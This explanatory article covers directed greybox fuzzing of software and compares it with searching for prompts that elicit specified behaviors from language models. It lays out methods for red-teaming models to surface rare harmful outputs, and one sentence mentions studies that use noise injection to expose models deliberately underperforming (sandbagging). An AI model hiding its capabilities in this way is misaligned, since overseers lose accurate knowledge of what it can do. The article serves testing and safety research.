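# Directed fuzzing as a way to elicit specific behaviors from language models

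## What are directed fuzzing and behavior elicitation?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer runs the software on many automatically generated inputs and watches for failures such as crashes. In directed fuzzing, the tester first picks a target, usually a line or function in the code, and the fuzzer searches for inputs that make the software reach it. Behavior elicitation is a similar search on a language model. The tester specifies a behavior, such as confidently inventing a legal citation, and looks for prompts that make the model do it.

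The software side is older. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues coined it for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Fuzzing is now routine. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects, has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026).

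Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering billions of queries a day will show even its rare worst behaviors. If a behavior appears in one response out of ten million, a billion queries would produce it about a hundred times, while a test of 10,000 prompts would have about a one in a thousand chance of producing it at all. Automated auditors, which are programs that probe a model for a specified behavior, mostly sample at random, and Skapars and Manino (2026) call that inefficient for the same reason in *BLOOM-WILT*. This is why researchers are interested in directed search.

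The term "fuzzing" also comes up in two contexts separate from directed fuzzing of language models. Language models help fuzz ordinary software, for instance by writing the small test programs through which a fuzzer feeds inputs to a library, as Kilian and Ingram describe. And some researchers call it "fuzzing" when they add noise to a model's internal numbers in the hope of exposing something hidden. The post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes this approach, and *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, by Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), applies it to deliberate underperformance.

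### The greybox loop

Most modern fuzzers run some version of a loop that Böhme, Pham and colleagues, in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, write out in a dozen lines:

1. Choose a seed. The fuzzer starts with a few inputs, often ordinary valid files, and picks one. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the fuzzer on which much later work builds, essentially goes round a queue in order of arrival.
2. Assign energy. Energy is the number of new inputs the fuzzer will make from this seed, and the rule that sets it is the power schedule. AFL favors seeds that are short, run fast and have often led to new coverage.
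3. Mutate. The fuzzer changes the seed at random: it flips bits, does small arithmetic on a value, substitutes a boundary value, deletes or inserts a block.
4. Run the program on each new input and check for failure. The component that decides what counts as a failure is the oracle, in the simplest case a crash detector. Failing inputs go into a separate collection for the developers.
5. Keep whatever did something new. If an input caused no crash but exercised a branch of the program that no earlier input had exercised, it joins the seeds. The fuzzer throws the rest away and returns to the first step.

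The fifth step needs a record of coverage, meaning which parts of the program the inputs have exercised so far. AFL gets this record by inserting a few instructions after every conditional jump when it compiles the program. Those instructions count how often each branch runs and take little time to execute.

A toy program in The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes the value of that record visible. The program crashes if its input begins with "bad!", and it checks the four characters one after another, each check nested inside the one before. With 95 printable characters to choose from, there are about 81 million four-character strings, so blind guessing is hopeless on a small budget. Starting from the seed "good", a fuzzer without coverage information generated 30,000 inputs and never got past the first letter. A fuzzer with coverage information, given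 the same seed and the same number of inputs, kept "bo", then "baof", then "bad4u", and so had three characters of the four. It took 4.23 seconds against 4.21. (It did not reach the crash in that run. In another demonstration, with 10,000 inputs, it did. These are single runs of a random process, and the exact counts mean little.)

Saving partial progress helped the greybox fuzzer. Each seed it kept left fewer characters to guess, so it could find the four characters one at a time instead of all at once. This works only because the program checks each character separately. If the program had compared all four at once, coverage would have stayed flat until the complete string appeared, and the greybox fuzzer would have had to guess the whole string at random, as the other fuzzer did.

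### How much the tester sees

Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by what they observe in each run. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyzes the program's internals, typically by symbolic execution. Symbolic execution translates the route to some point in the code into a path constraint, a logical formula that an input must satisfy to follow that route. A constraint solver then computes an input that satisfies the formula, if there is one. Greybox fuzzing lies between the two. The fuzzer collects approximate information that takes little compute to gather, usually coverage, and doesn't analyze what the program means.

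More detailed analysis of a program makes a fuzzer slower. Böhme and colleagues note that a greybox fuzzer can run several orders of magnitude more inputs in the time a symbolic tool needs for one. The categories also aren't strict, since some black-box fuzzers collect a little information about their runs and white-box fuzzers often approximate.

### Aiming at a target

Ordinary greybox fuzzing tries to cover as much of a program as possible. This makes sense when nobody knows where the bugs are, because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it has never executed. But testers sometimes have an idea where to look, and Böhme and colleagues list the common cases.

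One reason to aim a fuzzer at particular code is that the code recently changed. The Heartbleed vulnerability let strangers read private memory from servers that used the OpenSSL encryption library. It entered the library, which had almost half a million lines, in a commit of a little over 500 lines and went unnoticed for two years. A fuzzer aimed at the changed lines might have caught it at the start, while one that spread its effort evenly over the library would have spent nearly all of it on other code. Developers also use directed fuzzing to reproduce crashes that users report. For privacy reasons, a crash report often includes the chain of function calls that led to the crash but not the input, so developers aim the fuzzer at those functions. Directed fuzzing can also check warnings from static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it. Many of these warnings turn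 out to be harmless, but an input that reaches the flagged line and triggers the fault confirms that the fault is real.

The second step of the loop above can steer the fuzzer toward a target. AFLGo, which Böhme and colleagues built on AFL, does this by giving more energy to seeds whose runs came closer to the target.

Directed fuzzing depends on choosing a good target, and testers' intuitions about this are weaker than one might expect. In *SoK*, Weissberg, Imgrund and colleagues (2024) took more than 1,600 reproducible crashes from 97 open-source projects and tested which methods of choosing targets would have pointed to the code that crashed. Simple software metrics, such as scores for how complex a function is, clearly beat the popular heuristic of aiming at recently modified code. They also observe that a fuzzer aimed at bug-free code is unlikely to do better than an undirected one.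 Behavior elicitation has the same limit, because a directed search can find only behaviors that someone thought to specify or that it happens to encounter along the way.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the system draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and computes a fresh distribution for the next position. If "all" comes up, "the" follows with probability 0.77. The probability of a longer response is the product of such steps, so "all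 the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The same prompt can therefore yield different responses, and the decoding settings determine how much they vary. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable ones. In the formula from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, the system divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before converting scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the original probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. In the example, "all" would rise from 0.44 to 0.58, and "that" would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. A tester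 who samples at low temperature will therefore see rare tokens even less often.

The model's weights are numbers that are fixed when training ends. Its activations are numbers it computes as intermediate results while processing a particular input. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. One can therefore search over prompts without altering the model being tested.

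Because the network's operations are smooth or nearly smooth, one can also compute gradients. A gradient measures how much an output, such as the probability of a given response, would rise or fall if each number that feeds into it changed slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while a prompt search can use gradients with respect to the input. The prompt search is complicated by the fact that tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by small amounts.

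The distinction between black-box, greybox and white-box testing has an analogue for language models, though the terms have slightly different meanings. A tester who sees only the text of responses has black-box access. A tester who also receives next-token probabilities has something like greybox access. Skapars and Manino require only these probabilities from the target. In machine learning, "white-box" means access to weights, activations and gradients, which does not guarantee that anyone can reason logically about the computation, as a symbolic tool does for a program.

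### The elicitation problem

In the notation of the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a model is a function M: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of possible outputs. A test C: Y → {0, 1} returns 1 when an output shows the behavior of interest. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, elicitation would mean finding an x with C(M(x)) = 1. *Eliciting bad contexts* describes the same problem as finding a string that makes the model produce a bad result.

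With sampling, M(x) is random, and each prompt has an elicitation probability

p(x) = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

the chance that one sampled response to x shows the behavior. The task is then to find an x for which p(x) is appreciable, say above some threshold the tester sets. The threshold is needed. Under plain sampling every token has some probability above zero, so nearly every prompt could in principle produce nearly any response, and "can the model ever do this?" has the uninformative answer yes. A prompt with p(x) = 0.01 is a real finding, but the tester needs about 300 samples from it for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior even once.

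*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) distinguishes two versions of the task. In string elicitation, the target is an exact text y, and the search looks for a prompt x that maximizes p(y | x). In rubric elicitation, the target is a description in ordinary language, and a second model estimates whether the response fits it. String elicitation gives every prompt a precise score, but rubric elicitation is closer to what auditors usually want, because most worrying behaviors can be worded in many ways. Both versions also allow trivial solutions, especially prompts that ask the model to repeat the target text, so Li and colleagues add terms to their objective that reward variety and natural phrasing.

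With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a size that Adam Mickiewicz University's *Tokenizers* uses in its estimates, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷. But a large space can still be searched effectively. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ different files of a thousand bytes, and fuzzers find ones that crash programs every day because they use code coverage to measure their progress. Whether elicitation is feasible depends on whether a comparable measure exists for prompts.

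### Which part corresponds to which

The table pairs the parts of a fuzzer with their nearest counterparts in prompt search. A question mark means the pairing is in doubt.

| In a directed fuzzer | In a search for prompts |
|---|---|
| Program under test | Language model, with its decoding settings |
| Input file or message | Prompt, or a whole conversation |
| Target: a location in the code | Target: a specified behavior |
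| Seed | Prompt kept for further variation |
| Mutation | Token swap, or a rewrite by another model |
| Energy | Number of new variants per prompt, or number of repeated samples? |
| Coverage | Patterns of activations? Kinds of response seen so far? |
| Distance to the target | Probability of a chosen response? A judge's score? |
| Path constraint and solver | Gradients? |
| Oracle, such as a crash detector | A judge? |

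Coverage is a doubtful signal for language models because a standard model performs the same sequence of operations on every prompt, with only the numbers differing. In the toy program, an input that fails the first check never reaches the second, and the fuzzer can detect that. A record of the code a language model executes would look the same for a harmless answer and a disastrous one. (Some models send tokens through different sub-networks, but those are not labeled by behavior.) Distance is also hard to apply, because it is measured by counting steps between points in a program's code graph, and flattery or deceit has no specific location in a model to count from. Path constraints are formulas about branches, and a network's computation has few branches of that kind for a solver to work with.

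The analogy between a fuzzer's oracle and a judge of model behavior may be weaker than it looks. A crash is unambiguous, and Kilian and Ingram put the false positive rate of OSS-Fuzz near zero. But a judge deciding whether an answer was manipulative can produce both false positives and false negatives, and a long enough search will tend to find the prompts on which it is wrong.

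## How does a directed fuzzer measure closeness to its target and decide what to try next?

An ordinary greybox fuzzer records only whether an input did something new. A directed fuzzer also needs a number for how far each run was from the target, and a rule that uses this number to choose which seeds to mutate most. AFLGo, which Böhme and colleagues published in 2017, introduced a version of both that a lot of later work copies or tries to fix. *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* reviews 42 directed fuzzers, 13 of which use AFLGo's kind of distance.

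### Two graphs of a program

A directed fuzzer computes distance from two graphs that a compiler can build before the program runs. A control-flow graph describes a single function. Its nodes are basic blocks, sequences of instructions that always run together from first to last, and its edges are the jumps the code can make between blocks. An if-statement, for example, produces a block with two outgoing edges. A call graph describes the whole program. Its nodes are functions, and an edge runs from one function to another if the first contains a call to the second. In either graph, the distance from one node to another is the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

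The toy program that crashes on inputs beginning with "bad!" gives a simple example. Its four nested checks form a chain, so the first check lies four steps from the crash, the second three steps, and so on. AFLGo scores a run by averaging the distances of the blocks it executed. The seed "good" fails the first check and scores 4. The input "bo" passes one check and scores (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, "baof" scores 3, and "bad4u" scores 2.5. Each correct letter lowers the score. (An input that causes the crash scores 2 and not 0, because the average still includes the four checks on the way there. This will matter later.)

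### AFLGo's distance

Real programs have thousands of functions, and most of the code is in different functions from the target. AFLGo therefore starts with the call graph. For a function n, let d₁, d₂, …, dₖ be the lengths of the shortest paths from n to each target function it can reach. The function-level distance is

d(n) = 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₖ),

and it is undefined if n can't reach any target. Suppose there are two targets. A function at path lengths 1 and 3 gets 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4, while a function at path lengths 2 and 2 gets 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1. An ordinary average would give 2 for both. Böhme and colleagues chose the reciprocal rule so that being very near one target counts for more than being moderately near both.

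They call it a harmonic mean, but a true harmonic mean would also multiply by the number of targets. Without that factor, every extra target within reach makes a function count as closer. For example, a function two calls away from a single target has distance 2, and a second target two calls away reduces that distance to 1.

Next, AFLGo assigns a distance to each basic block:

- A target block has distance 0.
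- A block that calls a function from which the program can reach a target gets 10 times that function's distance. If the block calls several such functions, the smallest distance counts.
- For any other block, AFLGo finds all the blocks in the same function that make such a call. It adds the number of jumps needed to get to each one to that calling block's own distance, and combines the sums with the reciprocal rule.

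If a block calls a function that is two calls away from the only target function, the block's distance is 10 × 2 = 20. A block three jumps before it, with no other way toward the target, has distance 23. The constant 10 makes one call count as ten jumps, whatever the size of the function.

The seed distance D is the average of these block distances over the run that the seed produces. AFLGo then rescales it against the other seeds it has collected:

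d = (D − minD) / (maxD − minD),

where minD and maxD are the smallest and largest seed distances so far. The closest seed gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. The result is purely relative: a seed with d = 0 may still be a long way from the target, if all the others are farther away.

AFLGo does almost all of this work at compile time. It writes each block's distance into the program, and during a run the added instructions only keep a sum of distances and a count of blocks, in 16 bytes altogether. The split into two layers also saves time. An early version joined the control-flow graphs of all functions into one large graph, which took several hours to build, and computing the distances could take several more. For n functions of m blocks each, the worst-case number of steps grows as n²m² for the joined version and n² + nm² for the layered one. With 1,000 functions of 100 blocks each, that is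 10 billion steps against 11 million. Böhme and colleagues report that the layered version takes a few minutes to prepare a program, though Wang and colleagues cite a case in which AFLGo needed nearly two hours for a single small utility.

### From distance to energy

AFLGo uses the distance to set each seed's energy. It borrows the rule from simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. A search that only ever accepts improvements can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Simulated annealing therefore also accepts some changes for the worse, often at first and then more and more rarely, as a quantity called the temperature falls. (This temperature has nothing to do with the sampling temperature of a language model, beyond the shared metaphor.)

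In AFLGo, the temperature at time t is

T = 20^(−t/tx),

where the tester chooses tx, the time at which the search should have become almost entirely greedy. T starts at 1 and reaches 1/20 at t = tx, which is where the 20 comes from. A seed with normalized distance d then gets the score

p = (1 − d)(1 − T) + 0.5T,

and AFLGo multiplies the energy that AFL would ordinarily give the seed by 2^(10(p − 0.5)).

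If tx is 40 minutes, then after 10 minutes T = 20^(−1/4), or about 0.47. For the farthest seed, p is half of T, about 0.24, and the factor is about 0.16. For the nearest seed, p is about 0.76 and the factor is about 6.2. The table gives the factors at other times.

| Time | T | Farthest seed (d = 1) | Midway (d = 0.5) | Nearest seed (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 min | 0.47 | 0.16 | 1 | 6.2 |
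| 20 min | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1 | 14.7 |
| 40 min | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 | 26.9 |
| Limit | 0 | 1/32 | 1 | 32 |

The middle column is constant because the exponent simplifies to 10(1 − T)(0.5 − d), which is zero when d = 0.5. A seed's distance d determines whether its weight rises or falls, and distance matters more as the temperature T drops. At the start the fuzzer behaves exactly like AFL. By the end the nearest seed's weight multiplier is 1,024 times the farthest seed's.

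Even so, the nearest seeds may receive only a small share of the total effort. In *SELECTFUZZ*, Luo, Meng and Li point out that irrelevant seeds can outnumber relevant ones by orders of magnitude, too many for a factor of 32 to offset. If one seed has 32 units of energy and shares the queue with 3,168 midway seeds that have one unit each, it gets 1 percent of the new inputs in each pass.

### Why the search explores first

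A control-flow graph shows which jumps the code contains, but not whether any input can make a given series of them. Suppose a function reads a number n and, if n is below 10, jumps to a block that leads to the target only if n is above 50. That block is one step from the target on the graph, but no input can take that step. A seed with n = 5 will score very well, yet every mutation of it that tries to make the last jump will fail. The path that does reach the target may be longer and run through another part of the program.

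Böhme and colleagues justify the slow start with an example. One seed takes a branch with a short but infeasible path to the target, and a second takes a branch with a longer but feasible path. The first seed is closer by graph distance, but the second is more likely to have descendants that reach the target. Because AFLGo gives both seeds about the same energy at the beginning, the second has time to produce a descendant further along the feasible path and closer to the target than either seed. When AFLGo later starts favoring closer seeds, it gives most of the energy to that descendant.

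This works only if the exploration lasts long enough to find that descendant. If it doesn't, the schedule concentrates on the dead end, and T never rises again. Little theory guides the choice of tx. In the Heartbleed experiment, Böhme and colleagues set it to 20 hours out of 24. Wang and colleagues ran AFLGo for 24 hours on an XML library with several values of tx and got closest to the target with 16 hours. Of the 42 fuzzers, they found only one that tried to coordinate the two phases better, by alternating between them.

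The formula shifts gradually from undirected to directed search, although people often describe tx as a switch between the two. A quarter of the way to tx, the nearest seed already gets almost 40 times the weight of the farthest.

### Other ways a short distance misleads

A short path can also be feasible but unlikely. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the input x is a digit from 0 to 9. One destination is a single jump away, but only one digit in ten leads there. Another is three jumps away, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so an input reaches it about 30 percent of the time. Graph distance ranks the first destination as closer, even though an input is more likely to reach the second. They argue that this is common in practice because error-handling code is typically short and rarely runs, so a path through it can look like a shortcut.

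Averaging over the run causes a different problem, which Chen, Xue and colleagues, in *Hawkeye*, illustrate with a real bug from 2017 in a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled file. They simplify it to three runs. Calling the functions by letters, with T as the target function:

- The run a, b, c, d, T reaches the target by the long route and crashes. Its distances are 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, for an average of 1.6.
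- The run a, e, T reaches the target by a short route and doesn't crash. Its average is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.
- The run a, e, f never reaches the target. Its average is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

The run that crashes ranks last, behind one that misses the target. A long route raises the average distance by adding many distant blocks, even if it ends at the target. The average also leaves out f, whose distance is undefined because it has no path to the target, so the wrong turn doesn't raise the third run's average.

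With several targets, a seed that reaches none of them can get more energy than seeds that do. Wang and colleagues give an example of a graph with two targets and three seeds. Two of the seeds each reach a target and score 1.47 and 1.44. The third reaches neither, but it gets the most energy because its score, 1.27, is the lowest.

### What later fuzzers measure instead

Hawkeye, from 2018, adds a second measure to the distance. Chen and colleagues collect all the functions from which the program can reach the target, which in the example are a, b, c, d, e and T, and check how many of them a run covers. The crashing run covers five, the harmless run three, and the run that misses covers two. In the actual formula, functions nearer the target count for more, and functions that lie outside the set lower the score. The energy then depends on the product

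similarity × (1 − distance),

with both terms rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A long route that stays among the right functions now scores well on similarity, which offsets its poor average distance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a remaining bias, since a run can cover many of the right functions and still miss the target, but they think such a run is probably only a few mutations away.

Hawkeye also repairs the call graph. C programs often call functions through pointers, so the called function's name doesn't appear at the call. AFLGo ignores these calls. If d and e in the example both called T through a pointer, no function except T itself would have a distance, and the fuzzer would have no guidance toward T. Hawkeye estimates which functions each pointer could refer to and adds the missing edges. It also shortens the edge between two functions when one calls the other from several places,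 on the grounds that such a call is more likely to happen. Under its formula, a function called once, in one branch of an if-statement, is at distance 2.25 from its caller, and a function called in both branches is at 1.56.

Hawkeye also moves promising new seeds forward in the queue, whereas AFLGo keeps AFL's queue, in which they may wait a long time for their turn. Once a seed has reached the target function, Hawkeye makes fewer large changes to it, such as deleting or replacing whole chunks, because these tend to destroy whatever got the seed there.

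Most blocks in a run give little indication of whether it was heading for the target, so averaging over all of them blurs the distance. *WindRanger* (2022) counts only the deviation basic blocks, where the run left a path that could still have reached the target. It computes the seed distance from these blocks and from data about the variables that their branches depend on. In the "bad!" program, the deviation block is the check that the input failed, so "good" scores 4 and "bad4u" scores 1, which separates them much more clearly than the averaged scores of 4 and 2.5.

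Loops can also make this measure misleading, as Kim, Choi and colleagues show in *DAFL*. Their example is a program that converts Flash files and reads its input piece by piece in a loop. One seed is a malformed file that fails the first check in the loop, which stops the program at once. Another is a well-formed file that passes the first check but fails a later one. The well-formed file is more useful for reaching a bug deep in the parser. But AFLGo rates the malformed file as closer, with a distance of 34.5 against 36.75, and so does the deviation-block method, with 34 against 45. Because the code loops back to its start, a block later in the loop can have a longer path to the target than one at the beginning.

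DAFL avoids the loop by using a def-use graph, in which an edge runs from a statement that sets a value to a statement that uses it. Kim and colleagues start at the target and trace back to find the relevant statements, which are those that supply data to it. If the most distant of these is L steps away, a statement at distance x scores L − x + 1, and a seed's score is the sum of the scores of the relevant statements it executed. In the Flash example, the malformed file executes one relevant statement and scores 1, while the well-formed file executes two and scores 2, so the well-formed file correctly ranks higher. DAFL multiplies a seed's ordinary energy by the ratio of its score to the pool's average score.

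DAFL uses the same graph to decide where to record coverage. Ordinary coverage feedback favors a seed that enters any new code, even code that has nothing to do with the target. In the Flash converter, the main function can lead to 389 functions, but only four of them contain statements that feed data to the target, so DAFL records coverage only in those four.

DAFL's analysis leaves out code that decides whether the target runs but passes no data to it. One of the bugs on which DAFL did worse than its competitors occurs only if the program calls two functions in a certain order. The analysis missed the function that calls them both, because the value reaches the target through a global array and not directly from that function. Four of the 41 bugs in the test were of this sort. When Kim and colleagues added the missing functions by hand, the fuzzer became much faster on three of the four.

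### Stopping runs that cannot arrive

All these fuzzers let every run finish and then score it. Another approach is to stop a run as soon as it can no longer reach the target. This could save a lot of computation. Huang, Guo and colleagues found in *BEACON* that, for four known bugs, more than 95 percent of the inputs AFLGo tried in 24 hours never reached the target.

Beacon works backward from the target to find conditions that any successful run must meet. In one example, the target requires a variable w to be above 10. Earlier in the program, one branch subtracts 15 from w and the other replaces w with 15 − w, so w must have started above 25 on the first branch or below 5 on the second. Beacon inserts a check just after the program first sets w, and the check ends any run in which w is from 5 to 25.

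It is hard to keep the conditions both simple and useful. A quick analysis would merge the two ranges into the single range that contains both, which is all numbers, and rule out nothing. Keeping every range separate would make the conditions grow explosively with the number of branches. Beacon keeps them separate up to a limit, then merges the ranges that lose the least precision. Any imprecision only lets more runs continue, so Beacon should never stop one that could have succeeded. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it cut off about 83 percent of the paths that the fuzzer began to execute. This also deals with some infeasible short paths, because Beacon stops a seed that can't meet the conditions before the fuzzer can rate it as close. However, Kim and colleagues found that the analysis fails on complicated loops. In the Flash converter, it inferred no conditions from the two functions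 that mattered most.

*One Fuzz Doesn't Fit All* (Srivastava, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) presents SieveFuzz, a fuzzer that uses a technique called tripwiring. It determines which functions can lead to the target and ends any run that enters another function. Within the allowed functions, it tries to cover as much code as it can, without using conditions or distances. When a run makes an indirect call that the analysis had missed, SieveFuzz adds the call to its graph and updates the set of allowed functions.

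They use tripwiring because computing a distance for every input takes time and most inputs are useless. They tested AFLGo on a small language interpreter with a bug in its parser, which runs before nearly everything else in the program. AFLGo found the bug in one of ten runs and plain AFL in two. That is too few to rank the two fuzzers, but both spent time on functions that play no part in triggering the bug, and AFLGo did so even in its greedy phase. Tripwiring suits targets like this one, where most of the program comes after the target or has no connection to it. It can cut little if nearly every function can lead to the target.

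Reachability is also a weak test of relevance. Luo and colleagues describe a program that branches several times but arrives at the same line whichever way it goes. Beacon allows all the code in those branches because it can reach the target, but exploring it brings the fuzzer no closer. By their definition, nearly 88 percent of the reachable code in their test programs was irrelevant in this way. Their fuzzer, SelectFuzz, collects feedback only from branches that decide whether a run can still reach the target and from code that sets values used there. It also replaces the shortest path with an estimate of the probability of reaching the target, to account for paths that are short but unlikely.

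### Does the choice of distance matter?

*An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a better distance makes a better fuzzer by changing only the distance in AFLGo. The study compared three ways of combining distances: AFLGo's reciprocal rule, the ordinary average, and the distance to the closest target only. It also compared three levels of detail: counting only function calls, AFLGo's approximation with its constant of 10, and an exact count of blocks across functions. Each setting had ten runs of 24 hours, and the tests used six known vulnerabilities in three widely used packages.

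Fuzzing with the ordinary average was about 1.5 times as fast as with AFLGo's rule, averaged over the six bugs, and the closest-target rule did nearly as well. But results varied so much from run to run that none of the differences was statistically significant. The level of detail made even less difference, with AFLGo's approximation and the exact count 1.04 and 1.06 times as fast as counting only function calls.

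Ten runs on six bugs can miss a moderate effect, so this isn't proof that the metrics are equivalent. The schedule also gave them little chance to differ, because distance had only a modest influence on the search during much of the experiment. Wen and colleagues set tx to 21 hours, and with the ordinary average, four of the six bugs took less than three hours to find. At three hours, AFLGo's formula gives the nearest seed only about 11 times the weight of the farthest, a ratio that approaches 1,024 as time increases.

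The study's second result is harder to dismiss. Wen and colleagues traced each crashing input back through its ancestors to the initial seed. Most of these lineages had seven generations or fewer. The distance to the target rose and fell along the way, and the seed that finally produced the crash was seldom the closest in the pool and more often slightly farther away. This is partly expected, because the closest seed competes with all the others combined, and comparing success rates per mutation would be fairer. Still, if distance were a good measure of how hard the bug is to trigger, we would expect more of the final steps to start from the closest seeds.

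They also found that a new input was on average 13 percent closer to the target than its parent, with a median improvement of 5 percent. (In their conclusion, they write instead that at most 13 percent of new inputs were closer at all, which can't be right if the median is an improvement.) AFLGo uses distance to decide how often to mutate a seed, but the mutations themselves are random changes inherited from AFL and don't depend on the target.

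Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *HF-DGF*, nevertheless return to exact block counts. They compute the counts backward from the target without building the joined graph that was too slow for AFLGo, and they report that the more precise distance contributes to their fuzzer's speed. This seems to conflict with the finding that detail makes no difference. But they also average over fewer blocks, only those at which a run leaves the relevant code, so the gain may come from that change instead. They combine the distance with a measure of how strongly a run influences the values used at the target, because reaching a faulty line often isn't enough to trigger the fault.

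Wen and colleagues suspect that graph distances have reached a limit because they leave out the conditions along the path. Two inputs that fail the same check are equally far away on the graph, even if the check requires 1,000 and one input supplies 990 while the other supplies 5. As a possible way forward, they mention CAFL, a fuzzer that adds the gap between the actual and required values to the distance.

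## How do fuzzers satisfy conditions that random changes almost never meet?

Many file formats begin with a fixed value called a magic number, and programs that read them reject any file that starts differently. If the magic number has four bytes and the program compares all four at once, a uniformly random guess passes about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) tries. At 5,000 runs a second, that takes ten days on average. Eight bytes would take more than 100 million years. Graph distance doesn't help, because AFLGo's schedule can only make the fuzzer reach the right check more often and doesn't improve the odds of passing it.

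### Solving for the input

Symbolic execution calculates an input instead of guessing one. It runs the program's code with symbols in place of the input bytes. Suppose a program reads a number n, computes m = 3n + 7, and continues only if m equals 100. The engine records m as the expression 3n + 7 and, at the branch, adds the condition 3n + 7 = 100 to the path constraint. It then passes the constraint to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a constraint solver that can handle data types such as machine integers. The solver returns n = 31. A magic number is even easier to find, because the constraint already contains it.

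A solver can also prove that no answer exists. For the infeasible shortcut described earlier, which required a number to be both below 10 and above 50, it would report a contradiction.

Katch, presented in *KATCH* (2013), uses symbolic execution to reach recently changed code. Böhme and colleagues describe how Katch would approach Heartbleed. The faulty commit added code that reads a message's type and stated length. If the message is a "heartbeat" request, the code copies the stated number of bytes into the reply. The target is the line that copies them.

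1. Katch looks through the existing tests for the seed closest to the target. Suppose this is a message that gets as far as the type check but has the wrong type.
2. It collects the conditions that held at each branch along the seed's route, φ₀ ∧ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ ∧ …, where ∧ means "and". The condition φᵢ is the one at the type check: "the type is not a heartbeat request".
3. It keeps the conditions before the type check, negates φᵢ, and drops everything after it, because the later conditions belong to a route the program will no longer take. This leaves φ₀ ∧ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬φᵢ.
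4. It gives this formula to a solver called Z3, which works out new values for the bytes that encode the type. The resulting message passes the check and reaches the target.

This is a simplified case. The seeds in the actual experiment didn't exercise the changed code at all, so Katch had to negate more branches, and it hadn't found the bug after 24 hours. To leak anything, the message must also have a stated length greater than its actual length when it reaches the copying line.

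The best-known obstacle to symbolic execution is path explosion. Thirty independent if-statements give 2³⁰ routes, more than a billion, and a loop adds a route for each number of times it can repeat. Katch avoids exploring every route by always working on the branch nearest the target. But Böhme and colleagues note that this greedy search can get stuck at a local optimum and never reach the target.

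The engine must also express every operation on the route as a formula. Katch's engine, KLEE, interprets the program's code instead of running it, and may not support every instruction. Its solver may not support floating-point arithmetic. The engine also needs a description of what calls to the operating system or outside libraries do, and someone usually has to write it.

### Calling the solver only when needed

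Concolic execution, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", limits both problems. The engine follows one real input through the program and collects constraints only along that route, much as Katch does with its seed. Every variable has an actual value during the run, so the engine can replace an expression that is too complicated to solve with the value it had in that run. However, the solver then misses any solution that requires a different value.

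Hybrid fuzzing leaves most of the search to an ordinary greybox fuzzer. When mutation stops reaching new code, the tool runs concolic execution on some of the seeds and uses the solver to look for inputs that take the untried branches. It adds these inputs to the seeds, and the fuzzer goes back to making thousands of mutations a second. Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer report in *T-Fuzz* that Driller, a well-known hybrid fuzzer, found bugs in 121 of 296 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated bug-finding contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. AFL, which has no solver, found bugs in 105.

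### Descending toward the condition

A fuzzer can also measure how close an input came to passing a check, as CAFL does, and use that measurement to decide what to change. *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) turns each branch condition into a function f to minimize. For the condition a < b, f is a − b, and the search succeeds when f falls below zero. For a = b, f is |a − b|, which must reach zero.

The Angora paper gives the example of a program that reads two integers, i and j, after the first 1,024 bytes of its input and takes a certain branch if i² − 2j > 0. Angora therefore needs to make f = 2j − i² negative. It first runs the program once with taint tracking, which records the input bytes that affect each value. This shows that only eight bytes affect the condition, so Angora can change only those. It also infers that the eight bytes form two four-byte integers. If it treated them as eight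 separate numbers, adding 1 to the wrong byte could change i by more than 16 million.

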